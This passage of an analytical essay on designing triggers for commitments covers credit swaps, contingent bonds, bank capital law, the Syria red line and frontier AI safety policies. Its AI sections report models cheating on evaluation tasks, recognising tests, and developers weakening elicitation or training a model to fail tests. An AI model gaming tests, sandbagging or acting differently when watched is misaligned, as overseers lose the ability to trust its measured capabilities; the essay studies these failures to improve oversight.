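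The amendment also doesn't cover the opposite trick, which is to prevent or delay a default so that the swaps don't pay out. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that had represented an investor against the Hovnanian deal, gave the example of RadioShack, an American electronics chain. Sellers of swaps that expired on 20 December 2014 helped to fund a rescue package that kept the company going past that date. Buyers asked for a payout anyway, but their request failed. The newspaper publisher McClatchy agreed to refinance its debts through a subsidiary. The swaps covered only the parent company, so paying off the parent's debts would leave almost nothing that could default.

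The new test depends on why a company missed a payment, so it doesn't apply when the company pays. It guards against false alarms but not against missing a real event. A rule against engineered non-defaults would also be harder to write, because a loan from a worried seller of swaps looks much like any other rescue loan, and most people want struggling companies to find lenders. Quinn Emanuel suggested that some changes to a company's debts could count as a trigger, as they already do in Europe, but acknowledged that such changes are hard to define.

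Fletcher (2019), in *Engineered Credit Default Swaps*, argues that both tricks harm people outside the deal by making prices less informative, though she accepts that distressed companies benefit from them. She thinks existing market manipulation law probably doesn't cover these deals, since nobody lies and the parties usually disclose the terms. She would extend ISDA's test to every kind of engineered outcome and impose a duty of good faith on the firms that run the market.

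### When a price reacts to its own trigger

A trigger can also go wrong without anyone manipulating it, if its indicator depends on whether people expect it to fire. Some bank bonds turn into shares when the bank is in trouble, which cancels debt just when the bank would struggle to raise new money. Several economists have proposed using the bank's share price as the indicator, because prices respond to news faster than accounts do. The Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018) reports that losses on American banks that failed in the financial crisis averaged about 25 per cent of their assets, although on average the banks' accounts still showed positive capital when regulators closed them.

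*Contingent Capital* (Prescott, 2011) uses a simple model to show the problem with share prices as triggers. Suppose a bank has 1 billion shares and owes $1 billion on bonds that convert into 1 billion new shares if the share price is $1.50 or less. The bank is worth $2.8 billion in total, and every trader knows it.

If traders expect no conversion, the shareholders own what is left after the debt, which is $1.8 billion, or $1.80 a share. That is above $1.50, so the bonds don't convert. If traders expect conversion, 2 billion shares will split the bank's full value of $2.8 billion, so each is worth $1.40. That is below $1.50, so the bonds do convert. Both prices are consistent with the rule, and there are two such prices whenever the bank is worth more than $2.5 billion and no more than $3 billion.

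At the lower price, bondholders receive shares worth $1.4 billion in place of a $1 billion debt, so they could gain $400 million by convincing the market that conversion is coming, perhaps by selling shares themselves. Shareholders could gain the same amount by keeping the price up.

More generous terms for shareholders can create a different problem, in which no share price is consistent with the rule. Suppose the bonds convert into only 500 million shares and the bank is worth $2.4 billion. The price would be $1.40 without conversion, which is low enough to require it, but $1.60 with conversion, which is too high to allow it.

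*On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2015) concludes that such a bond has a single consistent price only if traders expect conversion to transfer no value between bondholders and shareholders. In the example, the bonds would have to convert into about 667 million shares, which at $1.50 each are worth the $1 billion owed. But conversion on those terms can't penalize shareholders for letting the bank take too much risk, and that penalty was part of the bonds' appeal.

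Four years later, Pennacchi and Tchistyi found an error in the proof (*On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, 2019). The no-transfer condition has to hold only at the moment of conversion, so a bond that penalises shareholders can still have a single price. Roughly, if trading never stops and the bank's value moves smoothly, traders mark the shares down as conversion becomes more likely, and the price doesn't have to jump when it happens. Two prices remain possible in models without continuous movement, such as Prescott's. Real markets close overnight and bad news can arrive all at once, so the correction narrows the problem but doesn't show that a drafter can ignore it.

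Laboratory experiments suggest that people find it hard to judge the price of an asset when that price can trigger its conversion. *Experimenting with Contingent Capital Triggers* (Prescott and Price, 2012) reports experiments with 424 students at Virginia Commonwealth University. In each session, ten students traded an asset worth between $2 and $8 in laboratory money. If the median price was below $5, the asset converted, which raised its value by $2 in some sessions and lowered it by $2 in others. In rounds where conversion was impossible, prices stayed close to the asset's true value.

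With the trigger in place, mistakes were common near the threshold. When conversion added value, the trigger gave the wrong result 38 per cent of the time for assets worth $3 to $5. For example, an asset worth $4 should have converted, but traders who expected it to rise to $6 could bid the price above $5 and prevent the conversion. When conversion reduced value, the error rate was 33 per cent for assets worth $5 to $7, with most mistakes close to $5.

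The experimenters also tried replacing the automatic rule with students who saw the price and were paid to make the right decision. In some conditions near the threshold, the students were wrong about half the time. A later experiment with 234 students found that human deciders generally made fewer mistakes than the automatic rule when conversion reduced the asset's value, but more when conversion increased it. Professional traders might do better than students playing for about $14 to $32 each, but they would also have far more money at stake and more reason to manipulate the price.

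By 2018, every bond of this type used accounting figures as its trigger, even though they arrive late. A drafter who wants the speed of a market price can reduce the feedback by making the consequence smaller. If only a tenth of the bonds in Prescott's example converted at $1.50, on the same terms, two prices would be possible only when the bank was worth between $2.5 billion and $2.55 billion, a range of $50 million instead of $500 million.

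### Weak tests of AI models

An AI developer often runs the test that determines whether its own trigger fires. Even without intending to deceive, the developer can lower the result by putting less effort into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can.

Suppose a trigger fires if a model solves half of the tasks in a test, and the model succeeds on 10 per cent of its attempts at each task. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 10 per cent of the tasks. With ten independent attempts and a way to recognise a success, it will solve about 65 per cent. A tester in a hurry might reasonably stop after one attempt. A developer will usually check its work after a surprisingly high score, but it hopes for a low score, so it is more likely to miss mistakes that lower the score.

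Anthropic admitted in its 2024 review of compliance with its own safety policy that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It concluded that its models were still far enough from the thresholds for this not to matter. That may well have been true, and the company deserves credit for publishing the lapse, but outsiders had to rely on its own estimate of how much the missing techniques would have improved the results.

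Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result may not predict what they do in ordinary use. In 2025, Anthropic reported that in about 13 per cent of the conversations in one set of evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true rate of recognition could be higher.

### One model, three time horizons

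Even a thorough test needs a rule for counting the results. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing the work. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the cheated attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

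An invented example shows how the counting rule can matter so much. Out of 20 attempts at long tasks, a model completes 8 honestly, fails 6 and cheats on 6. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent (8 of 14) if cheated attempts are excluded, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 per cent, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon only if cheating counts as failure.

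A trigger set at 40 hours would have fired for GPT-5.6 Sol under two of METR's scoring rules but not under the third. If the commitment didn't specify a rule, the developer could choose the one that gave 11.3 hours and reasonably argue that a model that cheats hasn't done the task. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a drafter should not have set the threshold at 40 hours.

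How to count attempts in which the model cheated depends on the event the trigger is meant to detect. If the concern is whether a model can do a week's work unaided, a cheated attempt doesn't settle the question, because the model might have completed the task honestly without the shortcut. The best response is to close the loophole and repeat the test. Until then, a drafter who fears a miss much more than a false alarm should count cheated attempts as successes. Counting them as failures would also reward a developer for not correcting the cheating, since more cheating would lower the model's score. If the concern is loss of control over a model, frequent cheating may itself be evidence of danger.

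### Defences and their costs

Using several indicators makes manipulation harder, but the rule for combining them has to suit the likely manipulator. A developer usually wants its trigger not to fire. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of keeping a dangerous model below the threshold on each of three independent tests. If one positive test is enough to fire the trigger, the developer has to succeed on all three, which happens 2.7 per cent of the time. If two positives are needed, it prevents the trigger from firing 21.6 per cent of the time, and if all three are needed, 65.7 per cent. Requiring only one positive is the strongest defence here, but it also causes more false alarms.

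Some manipulation aims to make the trigger fire. Hovnanian deliberately missed a payment too small to put its other debts into default. Credit default swaps that required both a missed payment and a wider default would have defeated the plan. But as ISDA notes, a company in real trouble may also miss a payment that small, and swaps with the extra condition would then fail to pay out.

Undisclosed tests stop a developer from preparing a model for the exact questions, but the developer also can't plan for the test or check whether it is fair. A neutral body could publish the type of task and a few examples in advance, along with a digital fingerprint of the full test. After the result, it could show both sides the test, and they could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed it. Once shown, each test would need a replacement, which could be expensive if experts take months to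 write it.

Outside testers have less reason to hope for a low score, but the developer often chooses and pays them. To reward effort, their fee could include a bonus for any score higher than the developer's own. The bonus would give testers a reason to look for what the developer overlooked, but also a reason to exaggerate, so someone else would have to reproduce the score before the bonus was due.

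An anti-avoidance clause covers tricks that the drafter didn't foresee. It might read: "If a party acts mainly to change the indicator without changing the underlying event, the decider shall determine the result as if that party had not done so." It applies whether the party is trying to set off the trigger or prevent it. The clause would cover a developer that trained a model to fail the test while keeping the dangerous ability, but not one that removed the ability, which is what the commitment is meant to encourage. The RadioShack rescue would still be a difficult case, because it did let the company pay its debts for a while.

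Like ISDA's amendment, such a clause needs someone to judge purpose, often from internal documents that the accused party holds. It also does not cover careless testing, which has no bad purpose behind it, or a company that rewrites its thresholds. To address careless testing, the commitment can list the elicitation techniques that a tester must use before a low score counts. The list will need regular updates as techniques improve, and a developer may do no more than it requires.

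## Consequences, escape clauses and later changes

A well-worded trigger that nobody can manipulate may still fail, because the party that promised to act may not want to when the time comes. It can decide that the condition is not met, rely on an exception in the text, or change the text. All three are more tempting when the promised action is more burdensome.

### Why costly actions raise the standard of proof

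Suppose a company must decide whether its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm, but the company would bear only 5 per cent of that, through lawsuits and lost business. Holding the model back would prevent the harm and cost the company a fixed amount. Holding it back is worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous, multiplied by the harm avoided, exceeds that cost.

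| Cost of holding the model back | Worth it for society if the probability of danger is above | Worth it for the company if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.05% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 20% |
| $5 billion | 5% | 100% |

At $5 billion, the company gains nothing by acting even if it is certain. Even honest managers who face a large loss will ask for another test or look for a flaw in the last one, and evidence that would have justified a cheap step will start to seem too weak.

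A drafter can reduce this pressure by starting with a smaller consequence or by giving the decision to someone who does not pay for that consequence. A penalty for releasing a dangerous model also helps. If holding a model back cost the company $1 billion, and the penalty added $15 billion to its losses from releasing a dangerous one, the company would hold the model back once the probability of danger passed 5 per cent instead of 20.

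### The red line in Syria

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Barack Obama told reporters that his red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said that crossing it would change his calculus. He did not specify a quantity or promise to act, but most listeners heard a threat of force.

The first reports of sarin attacks tested the wording. In April 2013, the White House wrote to Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used sarin on a small scale, but that, given the stakes, "intelligence assessments alone are not sufficient". Such caution was reasonable after the Iraq war, which the United States had justified with mistaken intelligence about weapons. But the White House was openly tying the standard of proof to the size of the response. In June, it said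 it now had high confidence and estimated that 100 to 150 people had died. In response, it promised military support to the rebels.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. The US government put the dead at 1,429, while British and French estimates were in the hundreds. This attack was clearly large enough to count, and Obama said he had decided to strike. But the British parliament had just voted against taking part, and he chose to first seek approval from Congress, where he looked likely to lose. On 9 September, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

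Critics saw this as a broken threat. Leon Panetta, Obama's former defence secretary, said that the country's credibility depends on a president enforcing the red lines he draws. Syrian forces also kept using chemical weapons. UN-backed investigators blamed the government for a sarin attack in April 2017 that killed dozens of people, so Syria had either kept some sarin or made more. Obama's defenders reply that air strikes could not have removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and that bombing the stores might have released them. Obama later told *The Atlantic* that he was proud of the decision.

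Both readings can be right, since the possibility of a strike probably led Syria to accept the deal. If disarmament was the better outcome, Obama could have originally threatened to strike unless Syria surrendered its stockpile by a fixed date. He would then have had a first step short of war, and Syria would have known how to avoid a strike.

### Bank capital and the law of 1991

US bank regulators had a similar problem in the 1980s. They let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the eventual clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991, Congress responded with a law that requires regulators to act as a bank's capital falls. Capital is what the owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and repaid its debts. The law uses several ratios, of which the simplest compares capital with total assets:

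| Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | The bank must submit a recovery plan within 45 days, limit its growth and stop paying dividends |
| Below 3% | The regulator must impose stronger measures, such as a sale of new shares or a merger |
| 2% or less | The regulator must normally take control of the bank or close it within 90 days |

The last level leaves about 2 per cent of assets as a cushion, so closing a bank there should cost the deposit insurance fund little or nothing. In 2011, after the 2008 crisis, the GAO reported that this had not worked. Every bank that fell through these levels and then failed had caused a loss to the fund. As a share of assets, the losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through the process. The inspectors general of three agencies reached a similar conclusion that year. Regulators had mostly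 closed banks promptly at the last level, but capital often fell only after other signs of trouble had appeared.

To see how the lag works, suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets and $60 million of capital, but $150 million of its loans will never be repaid, so it is already insolvent by $90 million. If it reports $10 million of those losses each quarter, its reported capital falls below 4 per cent in the third quarter and below 2 per cent only in the fifth. The regulator then closes it on time, but the fund still loses about $90 million.

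The law gave regulators less choice about the consequence, so the pressure shifted to how capital was measured. In May 2008, the mortgage lender IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company. The Treasury's inspector general later disclosed that IndyMac's regulator had let it count the money as if it had arrived by 31 March. This kept IndyMac in the top category, so it could keep taking deposits through brokers without special permission. IndyMac failed that July, at an estimated cost to the fund of $10.7 billion.

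The GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers tied to unsafe practices, which appear before losses. A drafter who makes a consequence compulsory needs an early indicator, and someone other than the committed party or a sympathetic regulator should check it.

### Three escape clauses for AI companies

An escape clause releases the committed party even though the trigger has fired. Trade agreements have long included such clauses. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country may temporarily restrict imports that seriously injure its industry, but it must first investigate and publish its findings. The restriction can last four years, or eight with an extension, and the exporting countries may seek compensation. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that escape clauses can make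 agreements last, provided that governments lose something by using them. Governments that lose nothing will use the clause whenever they like, but without a clause, a government under severe pressure may abandon the whole agreement.

In AI, the usual reason for an escape clause is a careless rival. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, described the original version in a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). A developer that believed AI risk was already intolerably high, and that stopping would make matters worse, could continue past its own threshold. But it would have to tell the authorities so, press for state intervention, and tell its staff and the public clearly that the danger had arrived.

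OpenAI and Anthropic have each written their own version:

| Clause | When it applies | What the company may do | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original idea | The developer believes that risk is intolerable and that stopping would make it worse | Continue past its threshold | Warn governments, staff and the public, and call for intervention |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Reduce its own safeguards in that capability area | Judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share evidence of this |
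| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has no significant lead, and no strong evidence that every close rival is safe | Continue developing and releasing models | Publish its reasoning, with extra approvals if it relies on rivals' risks |

Painter's version of the escape clause discourages companies from using it, because few want to tell the public that their industry has become intolerably dangerous. But he acknowledged that companies still had to work out what would count as advocating intervention. An audience member suggested that the clause meant "if someone else defects, you can defect as well".

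OpenAI's clause is the most specific of the three. Its conditions would stop the company from citing a vague fear of competition, although OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, says the clause applies if a rival "releases" such a system, but the framework says "develop or release", so an unreleased model could also be enough. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents companies from lowering their safeguards in turn until none remain, but it lets the least careful developer determine how low they can go. OpenAI also counts the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's carelessness could influence that judgement without the public acknowledgement that the escape clause requires.

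### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, set out required safeguards for each level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind. That policy already allowed for loosening in an extreme emergency, and the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without them.

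Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, requires a delay in only two situations. Both involve what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model, one that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about their own, and it will delay until its protections are as good as theirs.

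Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival. Close races are normal. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, relays the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second situation may be as rare as the first, because it requires good evidence about every competitor. If there are five competitors and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all five will do so is about 33 per cent.

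Anthropic made the change mainly because a lone pause may not make anyone safer. It argues that if one company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

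This argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model refuses least, so a pause by a careful company may change little. But each developer's models add to the danger of losing control of a model. Suppose four developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control in a year. The chance of at least one such loss is 7.8 per cent, and it falls to 5.9 per cent if one developer pauses. That benefit could disappear if the pause made the others more reckless or ended valuable safety work, but a company that relies on this possibility should have to argue for it.

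Critics reply that a commitment binds no one if it ends when it becomes hard to keep. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic board member who wrote that the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But being tied to the mast is the point of a commitment. Ulysses asked for the ropes because he knew he would later want to be free. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on and so made later coordination harder.

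Supporters and critics also disagree about what was originally promised. Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, supported the change. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant pointed out that the primer had discussed escape clauses. Another answered that it would be odd if a promise to delay "if needed" had silently meant "unless others don't". A drafter can prevent this argument by putting the exception in the same sentence as the promise.

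The critics are largely right about the lead condition, because it requires a delay only when delaying hurts the company least. A company with a three-month lead can pause for six weeks and still be ahead. The promise to match careful competitors is more useful, since it gives them a reason to be careful in public. Anthropic also kept part of Painter's idea. If it judges industry-wide risk to be high and uses the risks rivals pose to justify continuing, its Risk Report must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

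### A pause without a trigger

In November 2026, Anthropic moved the start of a model's initial training from November to January so that it could improve security and safeguards, according to *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report published by Global News. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Separately, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

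The delay shows that dropping the pledge did not stop Anthropic from pausing. The delay may also have cost less than companies fear. The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, though this is weak evidence because it is one day's price and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks. But Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long. It will extend the delay if it is not "satisfied" with its progress by January, but it has not said what would satisfy it. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that if the company ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how Anthropic would recognise that point or why it would then act.

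Amodei's essay also contains a small commitment with a clear trigger. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. A consequence this mild gives whoever has to apply it little reason to avoid doing so, but it may also achieve little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate and assumes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six waiting periods would add 84 days. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days per model as a rule for the whole industry, which would add 360 to 540 days.

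### Rules for changing a commitment

Some commitments need to change, because tests become obsolete and drafters make mistakes. But if the committed party can rewrite the text at any time, the promise binds it little more than its current intentions do. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish the new text as late as the day it takes effect. California's SB 53 is looser, since it gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and the reasons for the change.

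A better rule would let a company tighten its commitment at once but make it wait, perhaps for 90 days, before loosening it, so that employees, customers and regulators could object. If a company can't wait because of a real emergency, it should use the escape clause and accept its conditions.

Outsiders also need to see what changed. Anthropic lists marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but none for version 3.0, the largest. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but a table could have shown whether the company kept, weakened or dropped each old promise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) comes closer to this for the company's safety goals. It preserves the original text, target date and outcome of each completed or changed goal. The most useful addition would be to apply the old and new texts to the last few models and report any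 results that differ.

A company should not loosen a threshold or its required safeguards while a decision under them is pending. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards, ASL-3, by excluding more kinds of attack by insiders. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for a new model. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out one threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult", and two weeks later it replaced the policy. Anthropic called the first change minor and gave public reasons for the second, and both may have been justified. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a standard because the standard was wrong or because it was about to apply. To remove that doubt, a company could commit to judging every model by the stricter of the version in force when its training began and the version in force at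 its release.

An expiry date allows a commitment to end without a breach. A company might promise to keep a pause rule until the end of 2028, which is easier to honour than a permanent promise. But the promise could expire just when someone needs it, so the old rule should stay in force until the company adopts a replacement. Expiry suits escape clauses even better. A developer could suspend a safeguard for 60 days after an outside evaluator confirms that a rival's model has the same capability and weaker protection. The safeguard would then return by default, as the UN sanctions on Iran did, unless the evaluator confirmed the finding again.

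### Lifting the measures after a false alarm

A commitment should also state how its measures end. If a false alarm could stop a project indefinitely, the decider has another reason not to let the trigger fire. A clear exit makes the consequence less burdensome, so the parties can accept a lower threshold.

The condition for lifting the measures should be harder to meet than passing a single repeat of the test. The earlier test errs 10 per cent of the time in each direction. If its errors are independent and one clean retest is enough, the measures will be lifted for one dangerous model in ten. If the developer may keep retesting until it gets a clean result, 65 per cent of dangerous models will pass within ten attempts. If the model must pass both of two retests, only 1 per cent of dangerous models will pass, along with 81 per cent of harmless ones. The other 19 per cent of harmless models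 will need a different kind of evidence, such as an explanation of what caused the first alarm.

If the model was dangerous and the developer has since fixed it, the exit should depend on the fix lasting. Under the 1991 banking law, a parent company must guarantee a weak bank's recovery plan until the bank has had adequate capital for four quarters in a row. An AI developer could likewise keep extra monitoring for several months after it lifts the main restriction. Whoever declared the trigger met, or someone at least as independent, should sign off on the exit, because the company will be most impatient at that point.

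## What happened when AI models approached their thresholds

Between May 2025 and September 2026, several AI models came close enough to a written threshold that their developers added safeguards. In most of these cases, the developer acted because it could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold, although nobody had shown that it was.

### Safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required these for any model that could significantly help people with a basic science education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. But the model had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet,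 on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3.

To prevent misuse, Anthropic used separate AI models, called classifiers, to monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also paid outsiders to look for ways around them. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it limited how fast data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions. It had decided to build these protections after launching 3.7 Sonnet, before it knew whether the next model would need them. It also reserved the right to return to the older safeguards if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

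OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High capability, but it treated the model as High anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the extra safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious ones for experts to review. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating the following month, and the *GPT-5* system card explains the decision in almost the same words.

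Test scores alone did not determine the ratings. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the launch, notes that the agent did about as well as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on tests of dangerous capabilities. Yet OpenAI's safety case for the agent was its first to rely on safeguards and not just on what the model couldn't do. The agent's tools may have justified the change, but an outsider who knew only the scores could not have predicted its timing.

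The phrase "cannot rule out" lowers the evidence of danger needed to fire a trigger. Suppose one company adds safeguards only if it is at least 95 per cent sure that a model is dangerous, and another adds them unless it is at least 95 per cent sure that the model is harmless. If the chance of danger is between 5 and 95 per cent, only the second company adds safeguards. Poor tests leave more models in that range, so uncertainty alone is enough to fire the second company's trigger.

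That rule makes sense when the danger is severe and the safeguards impose a fairly small burden. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for applying it. Anthropic expected its classifiers to block some legitimate requests and to add only moderately to its computing costs.

Outsiders learn little from a precautionary decision. In the forum discussion *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader wondered how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but a company that acts as a precaution has not said that its model is dangerous. A government therefore can't easily cite the decision as a reason to regulate.

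The rule also stops distinguishing between models once the tests become too easy. By February 2026, Anthropic had reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Suppose every dangerous model passes such a test, and so do 80 per cent of harmless ones. If a model had a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous before the test, passing raises that to only about 24 per cent. Failing would rule out danger, but strong models no longer fail. The precautionary trigger then fires for every new model. The company needs better evidence to lift the safeguards or to justify stronger measures.

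### A trial with 153 novices

Some of that evidence came from a laboratory trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though participants worked with a type of virus used in gene therapy. About half of them could use only the internet. The others also had AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. These included two of the models that had received precautionary safeguards, Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from August.

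Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, although chance could plausibly explain the gap. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

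The trial had too little statistical power to show that the precautions of 2025 were false alarms. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

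Across all five tasks combined, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty roughly follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13 per cent chance that AI at least doubled the success rate. A company that acts only on proof of a doubling would call this a negative result, but one that must rule out a doubling before lifting its safeguards would have to keep them. A smaller trial would have left a wider range, so the second rule gives a company that wants to lift its safeguards a reason to pay for a large one.

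The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk, since both the models and people's skill at using them will improve. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would also have to do.

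A commitment that waited for a trial of each new model would always be about one generation late. The drafter could keep the safeguards in place until a trial shows the model doesn't need them, or make completing intermediate steps the trial's main outcome. Many more participants complete those steps than finish the whole task, so a trial of the same size can detect a smaller effect.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

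Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known types of weapon for people with basic training, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic kept its CB-1 safeguards for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and judged that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2.

The wording of the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds made both difficult to judge. In the April 2026 system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed CB-1. For CB-2, it acknowledged that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave significant help. It argued that this reading didn't match the risk it had in mind and said it would probably revise the text.

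The revision took effect on 26 May and was meant, according to Anthropic, to track the threat more closely. The old CB-2 applied to a model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, the model must be able to replace scarce experts. With its help, a well-funded team must be able to do the whole job without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred leading experts. The threshold therefore now requires more help from the model but less damage, which need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

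The new text is also more precise, describing the team (millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes) and setting the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But on 9 June, two weeks after the revision, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet had not crossed CB-2. Under the old wording, the result would have depended much more on how bad the resulting attack could be. Judging the model by both versions would have shown whether the revision changed the result.

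Whether the model had reached CB-2 may not have mattered much for safety. Anthropic plans to respond to CB-2 by extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and advising policymakers on specific threats. GovAI notes that the commitment to maintain at least ASL-3 at the weapons thresholds holds whatever competitors do.

### From "High" to "Critical" in cyber

In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an internal alert level that the company had set below its actual cyber threshold as an early warning. Google said that a revision in the next few months might reach the threshold and sped up its work on safeguards, which is how a staged trigger should work. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, nevertheless found it "chilling" that Google alone decided where the threshold was, whether a model had crossed it and what to do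 about it.

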